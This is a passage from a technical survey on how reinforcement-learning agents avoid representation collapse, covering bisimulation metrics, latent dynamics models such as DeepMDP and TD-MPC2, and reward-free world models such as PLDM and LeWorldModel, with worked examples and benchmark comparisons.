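Chang and colleagues prevent collapse with a term that spreads the representation regardless of the reward. Bisimulation methods instead use the reward to set how far apart two representations should be. Two states should share a representation if the agent can expect the same rewards from both, now and later, however else they differ. For example, clouds change what a self-driving car's cameras record, but not how the car should steer.

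### A distance between states

Let $r(s)$ be the expected reward in state $s$ under the agent's policy, and $P(s)$ the distribution of the next state. The *on-policy bisimulation distance* between two states $s$ and $u$ is

$$d(s,u) = |r(s) - r(u)| + \gamma\, W\big(P(s), P(u)\big).$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance from $x$ to $y$ is $d(x,y)$. Since $d$ appears on both sides, this is a kind of Bellman equation for pairs of states, with the reward difference in place of the reward.

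Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, trace this version to 2020 work by Castro, who also proved that the values of two states never differ by more than $d$. An older version, which takes the largest difference over all actions instead of following a policy, is impractical when there are many actions.

In the two-state environment, a reward of 1 for entering A gives an expected reward of 0.1 from A and 0.9 from B. Turning A's next-state distribution into B's requires moving 0.8 of the probability from one state to the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bisimulation distance between A and B therefore satisfies $d = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8\,d$, which gives $d \approx 2.86$. The values of the two states differ by only 0.47, because the agent usually switches states and the reward differences partly cancel, while the distance adds them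 up without regard to sign.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder so that distances between representations match this distance. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), pairs up recorded steps $i$ and $j$ at random and minimises

$$J = \Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\bar z_i, a_i),\ \hat P(\bar z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2 .$$

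The bar marks a stop-gradient. $\hat P$ is a dynamics model that predicts a bell curve over the next representation, and $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for bell curves. A latent prediction loss trains the dynamics model, and the agent's value loss trains the encoder alongside $J$. The reward difference $|r_i - r_j|$ is the only part of the target in $J$ that comes from the environment.

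On simulated robots with plain backgrounds, an agent that reconstructs images generally did best. When natural videos played behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than agents trained with reconstruction or contrastive losses. In a highway simulator, DBC drove 179 metres on average. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard agent for continuous control, drove 123, and DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and its own next representation, drove 107. The driving reward measures progress at every step, so it provides a frequent signal for learning the distance.

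### How rewards set the scale

Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states. The Wasserstein term cannot exceed $D$, because no probability has to move further than that. Hence $D \le (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \gamma D$, or

$$D \le \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no distance exceeds 10. If all rewards are zero, all distances are zero, and an encoder that matches these distances gives every state the same representation.

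The pressure to collapse is stronger here than in latent prediction, where the loss can be zero at every $a$ if A and B always swap. With the same codes $a$ and $-a$ and no reward, the bisimulation loss is the squared difference between the distance $2a$ and its target $0.9 \times 2a$. This equals $0.04a^2$, which is zero only at $a = 0$. Stop-gradient does not prevent the collapse, because the gradient on $a$ is still $0.8a$ when the target is fixed, so each step shrinks the code.

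The distance also depends on the agent's current policy. If that policy never reaches a reward, every distance is zero, even if other actions would reach one. The policy must then choose actions from a collapsed representation, which makes those rewards harder to find. DBC's convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that the policy improves continuously, an assumption that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong consider too strong.

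Rare rewards keep some distances above zero, but those distances can be tiny. For example, if a corridor ends in a single reward of 1 and a dead end always gives a reward of 0, a corridor state $k$ steps before the reward earns nothing until then, so its distance from the dead end is $\gamma^k$.

| Steps before the reward | Distance with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Distance with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
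| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an encoder that merges the dead end with the state 50 steps from the reward misses its target distance by 0.005, which adds about 0.00003 to the squared loss. The values of these two states also differ by 0.005, so the bisimulation distance gives the encoder no stronger signal for separating them than value learning does.

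It does better on neighbouring corridor states. The states 50 and 49 steps from the reward differ in value by only 0.0006, but the distance between them is 0.011 because their rewards arrive at different times and both mismatches count towards the distance. Even so, merging them does almost no harm.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proved a similar result for averages. If every state has a single successor, the average distance between two states that the policy visits equals their average reward difference divided by $1-\gamma$. For example, if one step in a thousand gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the average reward difference is about 0.002 and the average distance is about 0.02, although distances could be as large as 10. In a version of Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, with rare rewards, the measured ratio of these two averages settled at the predicted value.

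### Explosion and three remedies

They also found the opposite failure, in which the representations grow without limit. This can happen because nothing keeps the dynamics model's predictions within the range of representations that the encoder produces. Suppose the predictions always lie 20% further apart than the representations they start from. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target distance is then at least $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ times the current one. The encoder spreads the states to match, which spreads the next predictions further, so the distances grow by at least 8% in each round.

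If the predictions stay within a bounded set of valid representations, a unique distance exists and never exceeds $D$. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong keep representations and predictions within such a set by shortening any that are longer than $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(2(1-\gamma))$, so that no two can be further apart than $D$. This *norm limit* stops the explosion but cannot prevent collapse, since mapping every state to the zero vector satisfies it.

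They add two more signals to counter collapse. One is an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus for steps that the dynamics model predicts badly. It creates reward differences where the environment provides none, and it leads the agent to explore unfamiliar states. However, the bonus is computed from the representation. If the encoder is constant, the model predicts perfectly and the bonus is zero, so collapse remains a consistent solution.

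The other signal is *inverse dynamics*, in which a network predicts the action from the representations before and after it. This discourages collapse because a constant representation contains no information about which action the agent took. Some reward-free world models use inverse dynamics for the same purpose. It also lets the encoder ignore background noise that the agent cannot influence, but the encoder may ignore a distant goal for the same reason.

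In the Cartpole test, the team shrank the range of angles that earns a reward to 1% of its usual size. DBC's representations exploded and the agent failed, while DBC with the norm limit did as well as SAC. When they added random numbers to the observations, SAC failed too, but DBC with the norm limit and intrinsic rewards still solved the task.

In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, every agent without intrinsic rewards scored near zero. DBC with intrinsic rewards but no norm limit was unstable. DBC with both solved the task, and adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier. SAC, which has no bisimulation loss, also failed without intrinsic rewards, so the improvement may come more from better exploration than from preventing collapse.

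### What the metric adds to latent prediction

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five methods of this family with SAC and DeepMDP across 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven. On a task where a simulated walker had to run, DBC scored 24 out of 1,000, and a version with the norm limit scored 629. Adding layer normalisation raised these scores to 343 and 760, but it also raised the score of DeepMDP, which has no bisimulation loss, from 348 to 776.

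To isolate the metric's effect, the researchers trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data from a SAC agent. They measured whether this encoder placed two noisy versions of the same state closer together than two random states. It filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained only on latent prediction, and adding the metric loss to latent prediction generally brought no improvement. The greyscale video backgrounds common in earlier tests of these methods were not much harder than plain ones. The study concerns distractions rather than rare rewards, but it suggests that much of what these agents learn comes from the latent prediction loss that most of them include.

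### The zero-reward theorem and ReBis

Liu, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images*, state a theorem for the extreme case in which the reward is always zero. The bisimulation loss then has a trivial solution in which all representations are identical. One line of their proof bounds the distance between two states by the difference in their immediate rewards, divided by $1-\gamma$. The corridor is a counterexample to that bound, since the state 50 steps from the reward and the dead end both earn 0 immediately but are 0.005 apart. The theorem still holds, because the limit $D$ is zero when there is no reward anywhere.

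Their remedy, ReBis, adds masked latent prediction, much as I-JEPA does for images. It hides blocks of the images in a short sequence, and a transformer predicts the representations of the full images from what remains. An EMA copy of the encoder supplies the targets. The transformer also replaces DBC's Gaussian dynamics model, which can't represent two distinct possible futures. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists the Gaussian assumption among DBC's weaknesses, along with explosion and collapse.

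Masked latent prediction also has a constant solution, so ReBis relies on training not reaching it. A second theorem states that each gradient step on the prediction loss raises the effective rank. It assumes a linear encoder and transformer, no EMA copy, and random noise in place of masking. It also leaves out the bisimulation loss, which pulls the representations together when there is no reward.

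The experiments are more persuasive. In a sparse-reward version of Cartpole with image input, ReBis scored 518 out of 1,000. SimSR, a bisimulation agent without masked prediction, scored 103, and MLR, which uses masked prediction without a bisimulation loss, scored 67, so the two losses seem to work better together, although the agents also differ in their networks. When natural videos replaced the background at test time, ReBis scored 216 and SimSR 25. All of these agents can sometimes find the reward, so the tests do not cover the theorem's case.

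### Changing the reward term

The on-policy distance can also be zero when the rewards do vary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states in which the policy picks each of two actions half the time. In each state, one action has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but the rewarded action differs between the states. Both states have an average reward of 0.5, so their distance is zero although the agent ought to act differently in them.

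The fix is to average the differences between individual rewards instead of comparing the average rewards, which makes the reward term 0.5. This also gives each state a positive distance from itself. The fix doesn't help when there is no reward, because every individual difference is zero.

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, remove the reward term so that a world model can learn from recordings without rewards. They acknowledge that mapping all states to one point then minimises the bisimulation loss. To prevent this, they add a variance and covariance penalty adapted from VICReg. A frozen, pretrained image network supplies the input, but the small encoder on top of it is trainable and could still collapse.

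In a maze task, background changes and moving distractors reduced the success rate of DINO-WM, a world model that uses the pretrained features directly, by 21.5% on average. JEPA-Bisim's success rate did not fall. On the original background, JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 78% of episodes and DINO-WM in 80%, a difference of one episode in 50.

Toso and colleagues also prove a bound on planning costs in terms of the reward-free distance. That distance is zero for every pair of states, so the bound cannot explain which differences between states the encoder keeps. The compromise between the bisimulation loss, the spread penalty and the prediction loss must determine them.

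### Predicted rewards

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward term but computes it from predicted rewards. A network outputs a normal distribution over the reward for each state and action, and training keeps the distribution's width above a fixed minimum. The reward term is the average absolute difference between a sample $\hat r_i$ for one state and a sample $\hat r_j$ for the other. Two random samples are almost never equal, so the term is positive even where the real rewards are all zero.

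Their non-degeneracy theorem assumes a bounded (more precisely, compact) set of states, a fixed policy, and predictions that deviate from the true reward with a variance $\Sigma$ above zero. The proof also treats these deviations as independent bell curves. Among states with zero reward, the average distance is then positive and at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\sqrt{\Sigma},$$

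if the reward term has weight 1 and the next-state term has weight $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is about 1.13.

The theorem thus assumes the noise that keeps the distance positive, and assumes it has the same size everywhere. Every pair of states in a region without reward then gets the same reward term, even two images of the same robot in front of different backgrounds, which a bisimulation metric is supposed to merge. While the agent stays in that region, all target distances are equal. They push representations apart, as a spread regulariser does, but contain no information about which states are alike.

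The practical method gets additional information by training its predictor on the discounted sum of rewards over several steps, not just the immediate reward. It can therefore directly distinguish states shortly before a reward from dead ends, without waiting for the distance to spread backwards one step at a time.

Liang and colleagues tested their agent, TEB, on six MetaWorld tasks, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects using camera images and sparse rewards. TEB receives an exploration bonus based on its bisimulation distance. The table compares TEB's best success rates over three seeds with those of RAP, an earlier bisimulation method, and ICM, which explores by seeking out steps it predicts badly.

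| Task | TEB | RAP | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick out of hole | 93.1% | 50.2% | 76.1% |
| pick and place | 98.2% | 77.6% | 95.5% |
| push back | 98.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| close box | 96.8% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| pull with stick | 87.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% |
| push coffee mug | 91.7% | 79.1% | 87.0% |

TEB also explored more of a set of reward-free mazes than ten other exploration methods did. It trained no encoder there, so the maze experiments test its bonus but not its remedy for collapse.

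The most relevant comparison removes the exploration bonus and changes only the reward term. On most of the three tasks tested, predicted rewards worked significantly better than the environment's rewards. This supports the method, but the gain could come from the noise that the theorem describes, from summing rewards over several steps, or from both. Training the predictor on immediate rewards alone, with the same minimum width, would separate the two effects.

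## Latent dynamics models tied to reward and value

A bisimulation loss uses rewards to set how far apart the representations of two states should be, whereas a *latent dynamics model* predicts the rewards themselves. From a state's representation and an action, it computes the next representation and the reward, so an agent can try out sequences of actions in the model before it acts. A constant representation still minimises the latent prediction loss, but the hope is that it leads to a high reward loss.

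### What DeepMDP guarantees

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, worked out what the two losses guarantee together. With encoder $\phi$, the losses for a state $s$ and action $a$ are

$$L_R = |r(s,a) - \bar r(\phi(s),a)|, \qquad L_P = W\big(\phi P(s,a),\ \bar P(\phi(s),a)\big).$$

Here $\bar r$ is the model's reward and $\bar P$ its distribution over next representations. $\phi P$ is the true distribution of the next representation, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance used in bisimulation. If $L_R$ and $L_P$ stand for the largest errors at any state and action, the true value $Q$ of a policy and the value $\bar Q$ inside the model satisfy

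$$|Q(s,a) - \bar Q(\phi(s),a)| \le \frac{L_R + \gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ limits how steeply the model's values change with the representation. Each step adds at most $L_R$ of reward error and $\gamma K L_P$ of error in the next value, and discounting sums these to the fraction. A similar bound compares two states $s$ and $u$:

$$|Q(s,a) - Q(u,a)| \le K\,\|\phi(s)-\phi(u)\| + 2\,\frac{L_R + \gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

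If both losses are zero, two states with different values cannot share a representation.

A constant code makes both $L_P$ and the distance $\|\phi(s)-\phi(u)\|$ zero. For each action, the model must then predict the same reward in every state. If rewards range from 0 to 1, its largest error is at least 0.5, so the bound is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. No two values can differ by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so the bound holds but gives no information about how much they differ.

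If the environment has no rewards, or the reward depends only on the action, $L_R$ is also zero and the constant code is a perfect solution. The guarantee still holds because it covers only policies that choose actions from the representation, and with a constant code those policies behave identically in every state.

Networks minimise average losses, and Gelada and colleagues give a version of the bound for that case, which divides the average loss by how often the policy visits each state. Suppose one step in a thousand gives a reward of 1 and the model always predicts 0. The average reward loss is 0.001. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound allows an error of 10, the largest value any state could have, for a state that the policy visits once in a thousand steps. The bound is therefore weak for rare states even when the average loss is low, and under sparse reward the rewarded states are rare.

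### Collapse to zero on Atari

Gelada and colleagues first tried the two losses in DonutWorld, where an agent runs clockwise round a circular track and earns a reward at every step for the angle it covers. The encoder reduced small greyscale images to two numbers that captured the agent's position. When the world contained four identical tracks, the encoder correctly merged them.

Early in training, the latent code went to nearly zero for every state, so the transition loss almost vanished while the reward loss stayed high. The model took a few thousand updates to reach a solution with slightly higher transition error and much better reward predictions.

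Atari games were harder. In one experiment, only the two losses trained the encoder. C51, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, learned values from the representation without sending gradients back to the encoder. The representation collapsed to zero, and larger batches, meant to contain more varied rewards, did not fix this. The agent matched a weak baseline, C51 on a random, untrained encoder, only with an added loss for reconstructing the screen.

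The same losses improved C51 on most of 60 games when C51's gradients also trained the encoder. The transition loss alone did as well as both losses together, whereas the reward loss alone sharply reduced performance on Seaquest. The reward loss was presumably dispensable because the value gradient already grounded the representation.

Results on games with rare rewards were mixed. The best average score over training, with three seeds, rose from 15 to 771 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 790 to 838 in Gravitar, but fell from 1,190 to 755 in Venture and from 28,694 to 11,224 in Private Eye.

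Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2025), in *JEPA for RL*, found the same dependence on value gradients in Cart Pole, played from images. Their encoder was a transformer that read three frames, and an EMA copy supplied the latent targets. They ran each set-up five times:

- With latent prediction and gradients from the agent's policy and value networks, the agent learned fastest.
- With those gradients alone, it learned something but levelled off.
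- With latent prediction alone, the encoder gave every image the same representation and the agent learned nothing, although in some cases the encoder recovered when training went on for longer.
- With latent prediction and a reward for variance within the batch, the encoder did not collapse, but learning was much slower than with the agent's gradients.

Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every frame in which the pole is upright, so the reward is nearly constant and a DeepMDP reward loss would have been almost trivial to minimise. Values still differ between states, because a falling pole ends the episode and cuts off later rewards. The variance term also allows most dimensions to collapse, because it depends only on the average variance over 64 dimensions, up to a limit of 1. One dimension with variance 64 would satisfy it completely even if the other 63 were constant.

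### EfficientZero: too little signal for the model

MuZero, an agent that plans by searching a tree of possible actions, trains its encoder and dynamics network only to predict rewards, values and actions. It has no loss for matching the predicted next representation to the one the encoder computes from the next image, which is the loss that a constant code would minimise.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that rewards and values provide too little information to train a dynamics model well from two hours of play. Rewards are single numbers and often zero, and bootstrapped values are noisy. The paper's agent, EfficientZero, adds the SimSiam loss to MuZero. The dynamics network predicts the next five representations in turn, and each prediction passes through a projector and a small prediction head. The target is the current encoder's output for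 the real image, with a stop-gradient and no EMA copy of the encoder.

They then removed one component at a time and tested the agent on the same 26 Atari games and 100,000 steps as SPR. A score of 1 matches human performance.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| without latent prediction | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| predicting each reward separately instead of their sum | 1.482 | 0.552 |
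| without correcting value targets from old play | 1.47 | 0.84 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

Latent prediction mattered most, and a further experiment suggests why. Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a decoder to reconstruct the screen from a representation. The decoder could reconstruct the current screen whether or not the agent had been trained with latent prediction, but it could reconstruct future screens from predicted representations only for the agent trained with it. Without that loss, the encoder had not collapsed, but the dynamics network's outputs did not resemble anything the encoder would produce.

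Latent prediction does not help an agent find rewards. On Private Eye, EfficientZero scored 97, compared with 25 for random play and 69,571 for a human.

### TD-MPC2: a code that cannot shrink to nothing

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, applied a similar combination to simulated robots, with one group of settings for 104 tasks. For each recorded sequence the loss is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{3} 0.5^t\Big(20\,\|\hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(f(s_{t+1}))\|^2 + 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t)\Big),$$

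where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted representation, $\hat r_t$ the predicted reward and $\hat q_t$ the predicted value. CE is the cross-entropy, since the model predicts rewards and values by choosing among 101 bins on a logarithmic scale. The latent target again comes from the current encoder behind a stop-gradient. Only the value target $q_t$ uses an EMA copy, and that copy is of the value network.

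The new part is *SimNorm*, which constrains the representation itself. It splits the representation's 512 numbers into 64 groups of eight and applies a softmax to each group, so each group's numbers are positive and sum to 1. Each group then has a Euclidean length between $1/\sqrt8$ and 1, and the whole representation has a length between about 2.8 and 8.

The code therefore cannot vanish or explode. TD-MPC, the earlier version, lacked this limit and sometimes diverged when its gradients exploded. Hansen and colleagues consider SimNorm essential for stable training.

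SimNorm allows a constant code, since every input can receive the same values in all 64 groups. It also allows the differences between codes to shrink. In the two-state environment, let one group of two numbers be $(0.5+a,\ 0.5-a)$ in state A and $(0.5-a,\ 0.5+a)$ in state B. Each number again contributes $0.36a^2$, so the lowest possible loss is $0.72a^2$, which falls to zero as $a$ does. Protection against collapse has to come from the stop-gradient, the reward and the value.

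The loss weights make the reward term small when rewards are rare. If one step in a thousand gives a reward of 1, a model that always predicts this frequency has a cross-entropy of about 0.008. Perfect reward prediction would reduce the loss by at most that much, or 0.0008 after weighting. A squared latent error of 0.00004 adds the same amount after its own weighting. In a slightly unpredictable environment, discarding the reward information would therefore lower the total loss, unless it raised the value loss enough to cancel the gain.

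TD-MPC2 beat the other agents on average in a benchmark where 10 of 39 tasks have sparse rewards. In its ablations, normalisation, the regression objective, the number of value networks and the choice of actor each contributed to performance on three of the hardest tasks. The ablations did not isolate the effects of the reward loss, the value loss or the stop-gradient.

### A theorem about labels

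*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) studies a simplified TD-MPC2 with neither a stop-gradient nor an EMA target. The encoder $f$ is trained with a latent transition loss and an auxiliary head that predicts a label $p(s)$ of the observation, such as its reward. The paper's theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic and that both losses are zero for every observation and action.

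Suppose two observations share a representation. The head then gives both the same label, and since its predictions are perfect, their true labels are equal. The transition model also receives the same input for both, so after any action their next representations are equal. By induction, every sequence of actions produces the same labels from both observations. If some sequence of actions leads to different labels from two observations, their representations must therefore differ.

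If the label is the same everywhere, no sequence of actions can lead to different labels. The theorem then allows the constant code, which brings both losses to zero. Yu and colleagues summarise their result as showing that observations with different dynamics or labels have different representations, but different dynamics guarantee this only if they eventually lead to different labels. A maze's dead end and its main hall may share a representation if nothing in the maze has a label.

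At the other extreme, a single rewarded state can be enough to prevent collapse. In a corridor with a reward at one end, cells at different distances from the reward reach it after different numbers of steps, so a model with zero loss must represent them differently. The theorem doesn't cover losses that are merely small, and with sparse rewards a collapsed representation can have a small loss. If one step in a thousand is rewarded, a constant representation has a squared error of only about 0.001. DeepMDP's bound does cover small losses, but it gives no useful guarantee for rare states.

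The theorem also sets no minimum distance between representations and no minimum rank, so a code with one useful dimension can satisfy it. In a random environment such as the two-state one, an informative code cannot reach zero latent loss, so the theorem does not apply.

Yu and colleagues extend the argument to a limited dataset, where narrow coverage can let the encoder merge more observations. The encoder must represent two observations differently only if their recorded labels differ, or if an action recorded from both leads to observations that must themselves be represented differently. If an expert always turned left at one observation and right at the other, the data contain no shared action, so the encoder may merge the two if their labels match. If the data contain no reward, it may merge all observations. Adding data never removes a required distinction and may add new ones.

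### Counting objects

Their experiment uses images with zero to eight objects. An action adds or removes one object, the positions change at random at every step, and shape and colour stay fixed for an episode. The reward is 1 when there are exactly four objects. Reward has only two values, but the theorem requires nine different representations, because for any two counts some sequence of actions reaches four objects from one of them and not from the other. (The random positions break the assumption of a deterministic environment, although the counts themselves change deterministically.)

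| Training signal for the encoder | Result |
|---|---|
| latent transition and reward | nine clusters, one for each count |
| latent transition and a random linear function of the image | images kept apart, but not organised by count |
| reward only | three rough groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects |
| latent transition only | complete collapse |

A separate decoder, which sent no gradient to the encoder, could not recover shape, colour or position from the first encoder. It recovered position and some of the shape and colour from the encoder with the random target.

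The experiment supports the theory, with some reservations. Clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and the plots show them at their most compact. The reward-only run needed a learning rate thirty times lower to converge. A random policy easily reaches four objects, so the test does not cover rewards that are hard to find. Yu and colleagues recommend using the reward or a Q-function as the label, but did not train an encoder on a Q-function.

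### Dreamer without the pictures

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. A recurrent network keeps a memory $h_t$ of the past, the encoder turns the current image and this memory into a state $z_t$, and a decoder reconstructs the image. Reconstruction trains the model to retain information about the image even without reward. Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed reconstruction in *Dreamer-CDP*.

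They instead predict an intermediate representation $u_t$, which a feature extractor computes from the image alone. A predictor estimates $u_t$ from the memory, and the loss is $-\cos(\mathrm{sg}(u_t), \hat u_t)$. Since $u_t$ does not depend on the memory, the recurrent network cannot make the target easier to predict by feeding the memory's contents into it.

Hauri and Zenke used no EMA copy. Following the theory of Tang and colleagues that an always-optimal predictor protects the encoder from collapse, they gave the predictor and the recurrent network a learning rate 67 times that of the encoder. They kept Dreamer's other losses: predictions of the reward and of whether the episode continues, and two *matching losses* that pull the encoder's state $z_t$ and the model's prediction of it together.

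The agent was tested on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft with sparse rewards, for one million steps. The Crafter score gives more credit for reaching a new achievement occasionally than for repeating a familiar one reliably. The figures are means and standard deviations.

| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer (reconstruction) | 14.5 ± 1.6% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
| Dreamer-CDP, no gradient from reward prediction | 12.7 ± 1.6% |
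| Dreamer-CDP, no matching losses | 6.3 ± 1.9% |
| Dreamer-CDP, no prediction of $u_t$ | 3.2 ± 1.2% |
| MuDreamer (predicts actions and values) | 7.3 ± 2.6% |

Dreamer-CDP matches Dreamer on this score but earns less total reward (9.8 against 11.7). Dreamer's figures come from earlier publications. A version of Dreamer that replays selected experiences more often scores 19.4%, so the best result in the comparison still comes from a method that uses reconstruction.

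Most of the learning signal evidently came from latent prediction, since blocking the reward gradient lowered performance by only 3.5 points. The encoder in that run had almost no grounding and still did not collapse, which fits the theory that a fast predictor and a stop-gradient prevent collapse. But Hauri and Zenke did not vary the encoder's learning rate or remove the stop-gradient, so the ablations do not show which of the two was responsible. The matching losses are also a form of latent prediction, but they were not enough on their own, and the agent learned very little without the prediction of $u_t$.

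### Reward, value, pixels or random targets

One way to compare grounding signals is by the lowest loss a constant code allows under each. For squared loss, this is the variance of the target. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, all equally common in the data, with a reward of 1 for leaving the last cell, the reward's variance is 0.001. The value is $\gamma^k$ in a cell $k$ steps before the last, and its variance is 0.005 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.040 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A value target therefore penalises collapse about 5 or 40 times as heavily as the reward does.

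| Target | What the encoder must keep | Rare rewards | No reward in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward | which states pay now | very weak signal | nothing |
| value | how much reward the current policy will collect | stronger, once values have spread back from the reward | nothing |
| image | whatever changes many pixels | unchanged | unchanged |
| random function of the image | a mixture of visible details | unchanged | unchanged |

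Value targets help only once the value network has learned them by bootstrapping. Until then, they are close to zero and do not ground the representation. Lyle and colleagues found that value networks can lose feature rank during this period. Value targets also merge states that differ in ways the current policy does not exploit. Combining reward with latent prediction preserves more distinctions, separating nine counts in the counting experiment where reward alone separated three groups, but it needs a reward somewhere in the data.

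Images and random targets do not depend on reward, so they are safer when rewards are rare. However, they favour visually prominent features over those that matter for predicting reward. A random linear function mixes every pixel, so a small object affects its output as little as it affects a reconstruction loss. The encoder with the random target kept the objects' positions, which change at random and do not help predict the reward, and did not organise its code by the number of objects.

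How useful a grounding signal is also depends on what else trains the encoder. When C51's value loss already grounded the encoder, Gelada and colleagues found that predicting the next representation beat reconstructing the current screen, predicting the next screen, and predicting the next state's value distribution, which tended to hurt. When only the DeepMDP losses trained the encoder, reconstruction rescued it. An agent with rare rewards begins closer to the second situation, because its value loss provides little training signal until rewards arrive. This agrees with the MiniGrid results of Ni and colleagues, where predicting observations worked best under sparse rewards.

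## World models trained without rewards: PLDM and LeWorldModel

A robot can record its camera images and motor commands without anyone defining a reward. A *world model* trained on such recordings predicts how an action changes the representation of what the robot sees. A planner can later use the model to reach goals that nobody had chosen when the data was recorded. Because the model has no reward or value to predict, an encoder that gives every image the same representation minimises the whole loss, unless the designers prevent it. PLDM and LeWorldModel add penalties that keep the representations spread out. DINO-WM keeps its encoder fixed, and several methods from 2026 train the encoder so that the agent's action can be inferred from the representations.

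### Planning towards a picture

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, plan as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image into $z_1$ and a picture of the goal into $z_g$.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences. For each one, the predictor computes the representations that would follow, up to a final $\hat z_H$.
3. Each sequence has the cost $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$. The planner fits a bell curve to the 30 cheapest sequences, draws 300 new ones from it, and repeats this 10 to 30 times.
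4. The agent carries out the resulting plan, which lasts 25 steps, and then plans again from the new image.

This search procedure is the *cross-entropy method*. The experiments repeatedly use four simulated tasks. In Two-Room, a dot must go through a door to reach a target in the other room. In Push-T, a dot pushes a T-shaped block into position. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must match a target posture, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The start and the goal are 25 steps apart in the same recorded episode, and the agent has 50 steps to reach the goal.

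If the encoder is constant, every plan has a cost of zero and the planner chooses at random. If instead all representations, including predicted ones, become ten times smaller, every cost becomes a hundred times smaller and the ranking of the plans stays the same. Planning suffers once the differences between the representations of different states are small compared with the predictor's errors.

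DINO-WM avoids collapse by training only the predictor. Its encoder is DINOv2, an image network pretrained on about 142 million images. Training never changes this encoder, so it cannot collapse, but it also cannot adapt to the task. DINO-WM uses about 200 times as many vectors per image as LeWorldModel, so planning takes up to 48 times as long.

### Variance and covariance penalties in PLDM

PLDM, which Sobal and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the encoder and predictor together, with neither a stop-gradient nor an EMA target. Two of its penalties come from VICReg, a 2022 method for learning from images by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun. Let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of dimension $i$ over a batch, $C_{ij}$ the covariance of dimensions $i$ and $j$, and $D$ the number of dimensions. Then

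$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac1D\sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - s_i), \qquad L_{\text{cov}} = \frac1D\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 .$$

R2R2 uses versions of the same two terms. A constant code pays the full variance penalty, but a code that repeats one useful number in every dimension can avoid it. The covariance term penalises such repeats, so the two terms together oppose dimensional collapse as well as complete collapse. (Maes and colleagues print the covariance term without the square, which would reward negative covariances.)

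The two-state environment shows how the variance term competes with the prediction loss. If both states are equally common, the code $\pm a$ has standard deviation $a$. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the variance term, the total for $a$ between 0 and 1 is

$$0.36a^2 + \alpha(1-a),$$

which is smallest at $a = \alpha/0.72$, or at $a = 1$ if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.72. A weak penalty thus leaves a small code, but no positive weight leaves a collapsed one.

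PLDM also computes variance and covariance over time within each recording, pulls successive representations together, and predicts actions. Including the prediction loss, it has seven loss terms and six weights to tune. Maes and colleagues searched 256 settings on Push-T and used the best one for every task. That setting gives the action-prediction term a weight of zero, so their comparison does not test PLDM with all its terms.

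### How SIGReg tests for a bell curve

LeWorldModel replaces PLDM's penalties with SIGReg, a regulariser that Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025 and that also appeared above in value learning. SIGReg pushes the representations towards a *standard Gaussian* distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between dimensions.

Testing whether a cloud of points in 192 dimensions is Gaussian is difficult, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional views of it. It draws 1,024 random directions $u$ of length 1 and projects each representation onto each direction, which gives a list of numbers $h_n = u^\top z_n$ per direction. It then computes the Epps–Pulley statistic for each list:

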